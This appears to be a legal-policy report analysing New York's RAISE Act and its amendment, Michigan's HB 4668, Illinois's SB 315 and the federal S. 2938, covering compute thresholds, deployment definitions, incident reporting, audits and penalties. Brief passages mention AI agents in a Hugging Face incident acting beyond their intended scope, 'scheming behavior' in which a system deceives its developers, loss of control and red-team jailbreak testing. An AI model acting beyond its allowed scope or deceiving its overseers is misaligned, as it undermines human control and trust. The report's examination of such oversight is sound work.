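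The cost test used the prices cloud companies advertised, regardless of what the developer spent. On the chips in the earlier examples, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. A company that owned its chips and ran them for $2 an hour would have spent about $62 million. If cloud companies advertised the same chips at $4 an hour, the compute cost under the test would have been about $123 million, and the model would have met the test. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so using published prices probably covered more models than using actual bills would have.

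The June text added the words "final training run." The March text had counted all the computing used to train a model. The change excluded failed runs and small experiments, but it made the test less clear for models trained in stages. Suppose pre-training cost $90 million and reinforcement learning cost $30 million. The text does not settle whether both stages count. The developer could have argued that reinforcement learning was the final run, so the compute cost was only $30 million. The more natural reading is that the final run includes all the training that produced the finished model.

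The June text also applied to any "artificial intelligence model" and did not require broad training data or general output. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on DNA sequences alone would have been a frontier model if it cost enough. It probably isn't one under California's definition, which New York has since adopted.

### The distillation test

Under the June text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its teacher met both the 10^26-operation and $100 million tests and the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. At $4 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. A student with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations and cost about $7.4 million, so the law would have covered it. The provision was a direct attempt to address distillation, which thresholds based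 only on a model's own training compute mostly miss.

The bill's definition of distillation left developers room to argue that some models weren't covered. It included only "supervised learning", in which a model trains on examples that come with the right answers. A developer that used a large model only to grade a smaller one's attempts, as in reinforcement learning, could have claimed that it hadn't distilled anything. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, and the bill offered no way to measure similarity. A model distilled from another distilled model fell outside the definition unless the intermediate model itself met the 10^26 and $100 million tests.

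The duties applied to a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company with an ordinary frontier model already met the spending requirement, because that one model had cost over $100 million. The requirement mattered for companies that only distilled other companies' models. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling one would have had a frontier model but no duties, and would have become a large developer only after distilling 13 models at that cost.

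In practice, the distillation test would mostly have covered the smaller models of companies that had already built a large one. California's law lets large developers release those smaller models without a transparency report.

A company became a large developer only once it "has trained" a frontier model. If someone stole the weights of a company's first frontier model during training, the company would not have had to report the theft. The March text would have required such a company to publish a safety protocol before training began, but the legislature dropped that section.

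### Deploying a model by using it

The June text's most unusual feature was its definition of "deploy", which began "to use a frontier model". A developer whose staff used an unreleased model to run payroll would therefore have deployed it. Making the model "foreseeably available" to a third party also counted.

The definition had exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", evaluating "the frontier model or other frontier models", and complying with the law. The difference in wording between the first two matters, for example, when a company has finished model A and is building model B from scratch.

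| What the company does with model A | Deployment under the June text? |
|---|---|
| Trains A further | No |
| Tests A for dangerous abilities | No |
| Uses A to test B, another frontier model | No |
| Uses A to write the code that trains B | Probably |
| Uses A to generate B's training data | Probably |
| Uses A for payroll | Yes |

The bill's exception for evaluation covers "other frontier models" but its exception for development does not, so using one frontier model to develop another looks like deployment. The bill's testing requirement supports this reading. Developers had to test whether a model could be "used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, so the drafters had considered models that help build other models.

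The company could have argued that the development exception was meant to protect research in general, and that "the frontier model" meant whichever model its researchers were working on. That reading is hard to reconcile with the evaluation exception a few words away. The company would have had a stronger argument if it had built B by training A further, because B would then arguably have been a later version of the same model.

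In March, the exceptions covered only what was "reasonably necessary" for training or testing. After June, a company had to show only that it was using the model for those purposes, not that it needed to.

Counting use as deployment would have moved the main duties to an earlier date. In the California example, the large developer's engineers began ordinary work with the model in early May, but its transparency report wasn't due until the release on 1 September. Under New York's June text, it would have needed everything in place by May. It had to:

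- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services
- let those officials see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required
- record its tests, as and when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm

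### The ban on unreasonable risk

Even after meeting these requirements, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

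If a terrorist used the model to build a weapon, the harm would be attributed to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the terrorist's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented the harm. These conditions would have protected a developer whose model gave a criminal trivial help.

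The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official to approve the model in advance. The Attorney General could then have sued for a penalty or asked a court for an injunction. Because "deploy" included use, a court could in principle have ordered a company to stop using its model in-house. The company could still have trained and tested the model, since neither counted as deployment.

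Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's commentary from January 2026, pointed out that the act did not quantify how much risk was "unreasonable". Courts often apply reasonableness standards, as in negligence cases, but they can usually rely on earlier accidents and industry customs. A developer would have had little idea how much risk a court would consider unreasonable for a harm that had never happened.

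### From the signature to the amendment

In New York, a governor who objects to parts of a bill can sign it after the legislature's leaders agree to change it in the next session through another bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul objected in her approval memo that the June text would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The firm's earlier alert, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), reports that she signed "on the basis of this agreement".

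The law firm Davis Polk calls passage of the amendment a condition of Governor Hochul's approval. The condition was presumably political rather than legal, because she signed S6953-B unamended, and that text would have remained law if lawmakers had not passed the amendment as promised.

Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, it passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Senate version is S8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and the Assembly version is A9449. Davis Wright Tremaine identifies S8828 as the bill she signed, and the firm's description of the law matches the text printed in January.

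The June text was to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counted from 19 December, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. The June text may therefore have been in force for about a week, though nobody appears to have enforced it. The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027 and repealed the June text's provisions as of the same day.

### Who gained and who lost coverage

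The amendment takes its main definitions almost word for word from SB 53, along with the frontier AI framework and the transparency report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the revenue test as narrowing the class of large developers. That is true for start-ups, but the amendment also brings in some companies that the June text missed.

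| Case | June 2025 text | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $370 million | Large developer with all the duties | Frontier developer with the lighter duties |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue trains its first large model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $85 million | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
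| A company that already has a large frontier model distils a smaller one for $7.4 million | The student is a frontier model | The student is not a frontier model |
| A large developer's engineers do ordinary work with a finished model for four months before release | Protocol and safeguards due before they start | Transparency report due at release |

Without the cost test, the law will cover more companies as cloud prices fall, because more of them will be able to afford 10^26 operations. Under the June text, as under SB 1047, falling prices would have narrowed coverage by bringing some models below the cost threshold.

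The amendment also makes two smaller changes. The June text exempted accredited universities anywhere, to the extent that they did academic research, but the amendment exempts only those in New York State, plus Empire AI, the state's public-private research consortium. The amendment also drops the rule that a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model became the large developer in the seller's place. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained a model or begun to, so a company that buys a finished one may not qualify.

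### Seventy-two hours to report a narrower set of incidents

New York kept its deadline for incident reports. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. California allows 15 days. Suppose a company finds strong evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 February 2027, and takes two weeks to confirm it. Its New York report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before it has confirmed the incident, and its California report is due on 16 February.

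Like California, New York requires notice within 24 hours when there is imminent danger. This notice does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the state's web page.

The amendment kept New York's 72-hour rule but changed what a company has to report. The June text covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Such an incident had to be reported if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amendment replaces these with California's four kinds of incident, two of which, theft of weights and loss of control, must be reported only if they result in death or bodily injury.

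California officials consider the Hugging Face attack to fall below their state's reporting threshold. Under New York's June text, it would very likely have been a safety incident because it involved autonomous behaviour and probably a failure of controls too. New York has now adopted California's threshold, so it may receive reports sooner than California but will probably not receive many more.

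### The disclosure statement

Under the amendment, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, wholly or partly in New York, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state and pays its share of the regulator's costs. California has no equivalent requirement.

A company that keeps a model for its own engineers hasn't deployed it under the amended definition, but it must still file if it develops or operates the model in New York. The act doesn't define "operate". Running the model on servers in Buffalo surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether an engineer in Manhattan operates a model in New York by sending requests to a data centre in Texas.

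The statement mostly identifies the developer, giving its business names, main address, New York offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or earlier if the facts materially change or the model's ownership changes. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

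The statement looks a little like a licence, since a large developer may not operate without one, but the act gives the regulator no express power to reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous.

A developer that doesn't file, or that files false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A full year would come to $365,000, which is a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Wiley reads the act as also letting the Attorney General seek the larger penalties for a missing statement, because it is a document that the act requires a developer to transmit. (The daily penalty refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, so a company's lawyers might contest it.)

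The act divides the regulator's costs among large developers "pro rata" but doesn't specify the measure. If eight companies registered and the office cost $4 million a year, each would pay $500,000 under an equal split. Under a split by revenue, the few companies with the highest revenue would pay most of the total.

### A regulator that can write rules

The amendment moves oversight from the homeland security division to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers and has regulated their cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparably broad power.

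The act lists some items the office may consider requiring, including information about what happened after an incident and copies of companies' frameworks. A large developer that failed to send a newly required document could probably face the same penalties as for documents listed in the act. The office could therefore ask for details the narrower incident list leaves out, at least from companies that had already filed a report. Restoring the ban by regulation would be much harder to defend, since the legislature had just removed it.

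The office also has more control over when large developers must send their summaries of internal-use risk, which are due every three months by default. In California a developer can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, but in New York the office has to agree to it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for a different schedule.

### Penalties and injunctions

The amendment cut both maximum penalties to a tenth of what the June text allowed. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's sales. The March text had tied penalties to the developer's training budget. A company that had spent $1 billion training frontier models would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation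 and $150 million for later ones.

The amendment's removal of the injunction may matter more than its lower penalties. The June text let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to stop, but the amended penalty section includes only monetary penalties. Other state laws remain available and might support an injunction. As in California, the Attorney General's penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

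### The arguments over the changes

Hochul defended the agreement in a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Danny Tobey, a partner at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the two states might have produced the basic framework of a future federal law.

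Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, presented the agreed version as a victory over lobbyists and venture capitalists who had spent millions trying to kill the bill or water it down. Their announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, lists as one of the law's strengths that it "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations. That is more than California's $1 million, but a tenth of what their bill allowed when it passed in June.

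Hochul's complaint about specificity is persuasive against the ban, because "unreasonable risk" gave developers so little guidance. It doesn't explain why the amendment removed the distillation test, which set a dollar figure, or the word "use", which was broad but fairly clear. The amended text also has vague terms, such as a "substantially modified" model. The two deletions make sense mainly as concessions to match California's law.

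Matching California's law saves companies some work, because they can publish one framework and one transparency report for both states. They still need a separate procedure for incidents, separate filings on internal use, and a registration that only New York requires. Wiley concluded that New York had set "another unique state standard", in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

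### Registration before January 2027

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes Hochul's plans for it to oversee other digital technology laws as well. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the first full-time appointment on 21 September, a little over three months before the law's start date.

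Hochul said on that occasion that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. That would probably require a new law. The act lets DIGIT make rules "as needed" to implement its provisions, but no provision requires a developer to be able to shut a model down, and the additional requirements the act mentions all concern information.

The state announced in September that developers would have to register from November (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026)) and opened the registration portal on 10 November. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027. A state spokesperson did not detail how officials would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

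On the same occasion Hochul opened a research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and state capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre might provide some of the outside scrutiny that audits would have, but the act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

By late November DFS had issued guidance on some of the filings. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that each internal-use summary is due within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. DFS does not appear to have adopted any formal regulation under the act by early December. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

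A company's status at the 1 January 2027 deadline depends on its 2026 revenue. If that revenue is close to $500 million, the company may have to register before its accountants can tell whether it needs to.

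## Michigan and Illinois: spending tests and required audits

In 2025, lawmakers in Michigan and Illinois proposed identifying the largest AI developers by how much they spent on computing, rather than by how many operations they ran. Their bills also required a yearly outside audit, which California's and New York's laws do not require. Illinois later dropped the spending test but kept the audit in SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Michigan's bill stalled in committee.

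### Michigan's HB 4668

State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 on 24 June 2025. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a foundation model as California does, by broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. It has no separate category for frontier models, so it can cover a foundation model of any size if the developer is large enough.

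A "large developer" must meet both of these tests:

- It has developed a foundation model whose computing cost at least $5 million.
- Within the past 12 months, it has developed one or more foundation models whose computing cost at least $100 million in total.

Both use American cloud prices, as New York's 2025 cost test does, but they take the price when the developer used the computing, not when training started. MIRS's hearing report, *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, described the two tests as alternatives. If either test were enough on its own, every start-up with one $5 million model would have been covered.

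Because the $100 million test covers only the previous 12 months, a company can drop out of the category. If it finished models in March 2026 that cost $130 million and developed nothing afterward, it would stop being a large developer a year later. The bill doesn't settle how to count a training run that began before the 12-month period or is still going.

Michigan's bill defines "deploy" as using a foundation model or making it foreseeably available to third parties, except as "reasonably necessary" to develop that model or to evaluate it or other foundation models. Ordinary internal use therefore counts as deployment, as it did in New York's 2025 text. Deployment matters less in Michigan's bill, though, because the bill doesn't ban dangerous deployments. A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety and security protocol whether or not it had deployed anything.

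The company would also have to publish a transparency report at least every 90 days. For each type of critical risk, the report would include any change in the assessment of the company's most dangerous model, "whether deployed or not". It would also explain any decision to deploy a model riskier than those the company had already deployed.

Each report would cover the period from 120 to 30 days before publication. Suppose a company's engineers start ordinary work with such a model on 1 May and the company releases it on 1 September. A report published on 1 July would cover 3 March to 1 June, so the public could read about the decision two months before the release. California's transparency report would not be due until the release.

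The bill has made little progress. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported its poor prospects within three weeks of its introduction. Lightner chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the committee voted 10–0 to send the bill to the Communications and Technology Committee without recommending passage, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for 11 September. A June 2026 copy of LegiPlex's *House Bill 4668* showed no action after September 2025. The bill will lapse unless lawmakers pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends, and they would have to change its start date of 1 January 2026.

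### How Illinois reached SB 315

Illinois started with a similar bill, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 3506. The original version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, covered anyone who had trained a single foundation model with at least $100 million of computing. On 18 March 2025, Didech filed a replacement, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which used almost the same two spending tests as Michigan's bill three months later and counted a developer's own use as deployment. He filed another replacement on 8 April, but three days later the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025).

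Senator Mary Edly-Allen took a different approach in February 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which used California's terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". Didech's new bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, combined audits of large frontier developers with child-protection rules for chatbots.

Illinois passed SB 315, which began in January 2025 as a bill on an unrelated subject. In May 2026 senators replaced its text with a version of the frontier law that included audits. The Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 the next week, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

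### The definitions in SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, as enacted, keeps California's thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

"Deploy" means to make a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer's own use no longer counts. California's exception for access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model is wider in Illinois, which adds "researching." A developer could therefore give a university an unreleased model to study without owing a transparency report.

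The definition of a frontier developer also differs slightly from California's. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California's covers a person who has trained one. A company that has finished training its only frontier model could argue that it no longer trains one. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would free the company of its duties while it was still selling the model.

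The other duties mostly follow New York's amended law, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a disclosure statement that large developers must renew every year. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the framework and the audit, do not apply until 2028. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mistakenly gives 2028 as the law's start date.

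### A company with $120 million of smaller models

Suppose a company trains six foundation models in a year, each using $20 million of computing at a cloud price of $4 per chip-hour. With the same chips and utilisation as in the earlier examples, each model takes about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, or a sixth of Illinois's threshold.

The company meets Michigan's test because each model cost more than $5 million and the year's total is above $100 million. The company does not meet the test in SB 315, even if its revenue is $50 billion, because it has no frontier model and so is not a frontier developer.

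The result in Illinois could change if each model were a further-trained version of the previous one. The sixth version would have cumulative training compute of about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a seventh would exceed it.

| Company's models over 12 months | Michigan's HB 4668 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate models at $20 million each | Large developer | Not covered |
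| Thirty separate models at $4 million each | Not covered | Not covered |
| One model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, costing $85 million; revenue of $2 billion | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| One model with 3 × 10^26 operations, costing $370 million; revenue of $50 million | Large developer | Frontier developer, with no audit |

As Didech introduced it, Illinois's HB 3506 would not have covered the company with six models, because no single model cost $100 million. The March amendment would have covered it.

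Michigan's spending test makes sense if the aim is to cover companies with large research programmes, which may have several models that deserve attention. It is a poor way to find the company with the most capable model, because that company may have spent less in total.

### What a developer has to know before training

For a compute test, a developer can estimate a model's compute using only its own plans for the model's size, training data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the hardest of these to predict, but the estimate doesn't depend on anyone else's prices. SB 315 also uses revenue, which a company knows soon after the year ends.

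Under a spending test, developers have to forecast cloud prices. Suppose a developer plans to use 30 million chip-hours over the next year. That would cost $96 million at $3.20 per chip-hour and $105 million at $3.50. Michigan's bill uses the price when the computing takes place, so the developer can't be sure at the start whether its spending will exceed $100 million. The number of operations is about 9.7 × 10^25 at either price.

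If utilisation is 30 percent instead of 40 percent, the same training takes 40 million chip-hours and costs $128 million at the lower price. A developer could therefore come under Michigan's bill by using its chips inefficiently. It would also have to count the cost of every other foundation model it developed within the 12 months.

The March 2025 amendment in Illinois addressed part of this problem by basing the $5 million test on prices at the start of training, but the $100 million test still used later prices.

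The uncertainty would do less harm in Michigan than it might elsewhere, because the duties apply only to a company that "has developed" enough models. A developer could keep a running total of its spending and prepare as it approached $100 million. But it could finish its first very large training run before it was required to have a safety protocol. In Illinois, by contrast, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model.

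### What the auditors would check

Under Michigan's bill, a "reputable third-party auditor" would report at least once a year on whether the developer had followed its own protocol. The auditor would also identify any part of the protocol too unclear to test, and any suspected breach of the rules on false statements, redactions and record-keeping. The audit team would need at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in foundation model safety. The developer would have to publish the report within 90 days of its completion.

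SB 315's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, if that is later. A company that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and come under the audit duty on 1 April. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Its report must include:

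- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections. An auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, since the framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them.

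Illinois has stricter rules on independence than Michigan proposed. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying.

Illinois gets less information than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Michigan's bill would have let its attorney general inspect the unredacted version.

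### The arguments over audits

California's law leaves developers to judge their own compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could read OpenAI's framework but not its internal test results. An auditor with access to both could have given an informed opinion on whether OpenAI had kept its promises, though a yearly audit might have come months after the release.

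TechNet, a technology trade group, told an Illinois committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The act narrows the task by having auditors compare a company's conduct with written commitments rather than decide whether a model is safe. But auditors still need discretion to judge "substantial" compliance and the quality of internal controls. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which gives them little guidance if nobody has agreed on standards for frontier AI.

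There may also be too few qualified auditors. CBS News reported that Didech, a sponsor of the act, said lawmakers had found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms that could do the work, but Didech's assurance gives no number of firms. Demand should be small, at five to eight audits a year if the Illinois law covers about as many companies as Brookings estimated for California's. The independence rule could shrink the supply of auditors, since the act doesn't define "financial interest" and an accounting firm that sells other services to a developer might not qualify.

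Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). This is a weak objection to SB 315, which requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It applies better to Michigan's bill, which could require an audit of a start-up with no sales, although a start-up that had used $100 million of computing could presumably pay for an audit.

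Kudon also worried that audits would disrupt the common standard companies wanted from the states. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the Michigan Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern about conflicting state rules and warned that HB 4668 could harm open-source development. In Illinois, the audit mostly checks documents that California and New York already require, so the extra work is the audit itself. SB 315 also lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state has recognised as equivalent, but only if that rule requires comparable audits.

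Other critics think the audit doesn't go far enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape SB 315, told NPR Illinois that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge the risk itself and whether a model is ready for release. Under the current law, a company with an undemanding framework could get a clean audit every year. Michigan's auditors would have had to point out promises too vague to test, but not clear promises that were too weak.

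## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: no deployment without federal testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy a very large model unless they take part. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. Federal officials would test the models, whereas under Illinois's law an auditor will check whether a company kept its own promises. The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, although some press reports described it as federal approval of new models.

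### Which systems and developers the bill covers

The bill applies to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which means an AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition doesn't require broad training data or general output, so it would cover a model that ranks advertisements or analyzes DNA if its training exceeded that threshold. Because the bill has no revenue test, a university or a start-up with no sales that trained such a system would have the same duties as OpenAI.

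Unlike California's law, the bill has no clause that adds the computing used in later training to that of the original run. The total most naturally includes both, because the finished system "was trained using" both, but a developer near the threshold could dispute this. The bill also defines "computing power" oddly, as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. Officials could cite that definition to count the operations that generate answers during reinforcement learning. The definition shouldn't add the computing used to serve customers, because the threshold covers only computing used for training.

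A covered developer is a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commerce across state or national borders. Taking "steps to initiate" a training run is enough to qualify. The definition is wider than California's in several ways.

| Case | California's SB 53 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up with no revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered, with the lighter duties | Covered, with all the duties |
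| A company trains a model on DNA sequences alone with 2 × 10^26 operations | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A company buys a finished frontier model and all the rights to it | Probably not covered | Covered, as an owner |
| A company substantially modifies someone else's open-weight frontier model, using 10^22 operations | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A company has scheduled a run of 2 × 10^26 operations for next month | Not covered | Possibly covered |

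The words "substantially modifies" close the gap that California's law leaves for companies that build on open weights. They also recreate Lawfare's Airbnb problem, because a company that fine-tunes a large model for customer service could become a covered developer if the change is substantial, and the bill doesn't define "substantially".

The last case in the table depends on which preparations count as "steps to initiate" a run. Loading the data onto the chips probably counts, but signing a lease for a data centre probably doesn't. The words about initiating a run would have almost no effect if the definition of an advanced system applied only once training had passed 10^26 operations, though a developer could object that no such system exists before then.

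### Whether API access counts as deployment

The bill defines "deploy" as to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes releasing an open-source system. A developer's own use is therefore not deployment. It is less clear whether selling API access counts, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The argument that offering a system through an API is not deployment rests on the word "custody", which ordinarily means possession. If the system itself must leave the developer's custody, then publishing the weights or giving a customer a copy is deployment, but answering requests over the internet is not. The definition's only example, open-source release, fits this reading.

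Selling access to a model on the developer's own servers probably counts as deployment. The phrase "outside the custody of the developer" may describe where the access takes place. "Release" and "sell" already cover most ways of handing a system over, so "otherwise provide access" would add little if the system had to change hands. An AI system under the bill can also be a "program, or tool", and a customer who logs in to a chatbot clearly has access to one. The opposite reading would exempt the way most leading American models reach their users. Oddly, a developer that sold access from its own servers would not have deployed the model, but it might have if it sold the same access through a cloud company that held a copy of the weights.

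The ambiguity in "deploy" matters less than it would in California, because developers must take part in the programme whether or not they have deployed anything. A company that refused would face the daily fine on either reading. The meaning of "deploy" would determine whether the release was also unlawful, and perhaps whether the company faced a second fine.

Unlike SB 53's definition of deployment, the bill's has no exception for outside testing. If API access counts as deployment, a developer that lets a contractor test an unreleased model through an API has deployed it, and would have to be in compliance before the contractor started work.

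### From a request to a fine

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. Each covered developer would then have to participate and supply, on request, whatever is "necessary to carry out the program". That may include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how the developer trained it.

The bill makes participation in the testing programme mandatory but doesn't define it. The programme must "offer" classified testing, which suggests that a developer could decline a particular test, though the mandate would mean little if developers could decline every test. Red teams with the skill of "sophisticated malicious actors" would try to jailbreak each system by bypassing its safeguards. The programme would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

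The testers would estimate how likely a system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, the risk that an enemy turns a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who built or run it. It also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which would be hard to test for in a laboratory.

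S. 2938 defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A customer-service bot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would technically qualify. The Hugging Face attack would have qualified too, because OpenAI's agents acted well beyond their intended scope. But the bill doesn't require anyone to report incidents, so the definition only guides what testers look for.

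Under the bill, the fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation and has no upper limit, whereas SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Suppose the Secretary asks for a model's weights on 1 August, and the company refuses but releases the model as planned on 1 September. By the end of 30 September, the company would owe at least $30 million for the release alone. The bill sets no deadline for answering a request, so it is unclear on which day in August the refusal itself would have become a violation. The federal fine doesn't vary with revenue, and the bill doesn't specify who would impose it.

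*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, mostly favours the bill but criticises it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The bill doesn't require automatic disclosure at those stages, but the Secretary could request the weights of a model in internal use, because the duty to supply material applies before deployment. The harder problem is that officials would first have to know the model existed, and the bill doesn't expressly require developers to tell them. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting proposal would have required developers to do so.

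### Whether a bad result would block a release

Section 4 bans deployment by anyone who has not met two duties, taking part in the testing and supplying material, and neither depends on how the model performs. The bill sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to reject a model. If the testers found that a model gave expert help with a biological weapon, they would report this and could recommend ways to contain it, but a developer that had met both duties could still lawfully release the model. New York's dropped ban on unreasonable risk, by contrast, would have blocked release because of the danger itself.

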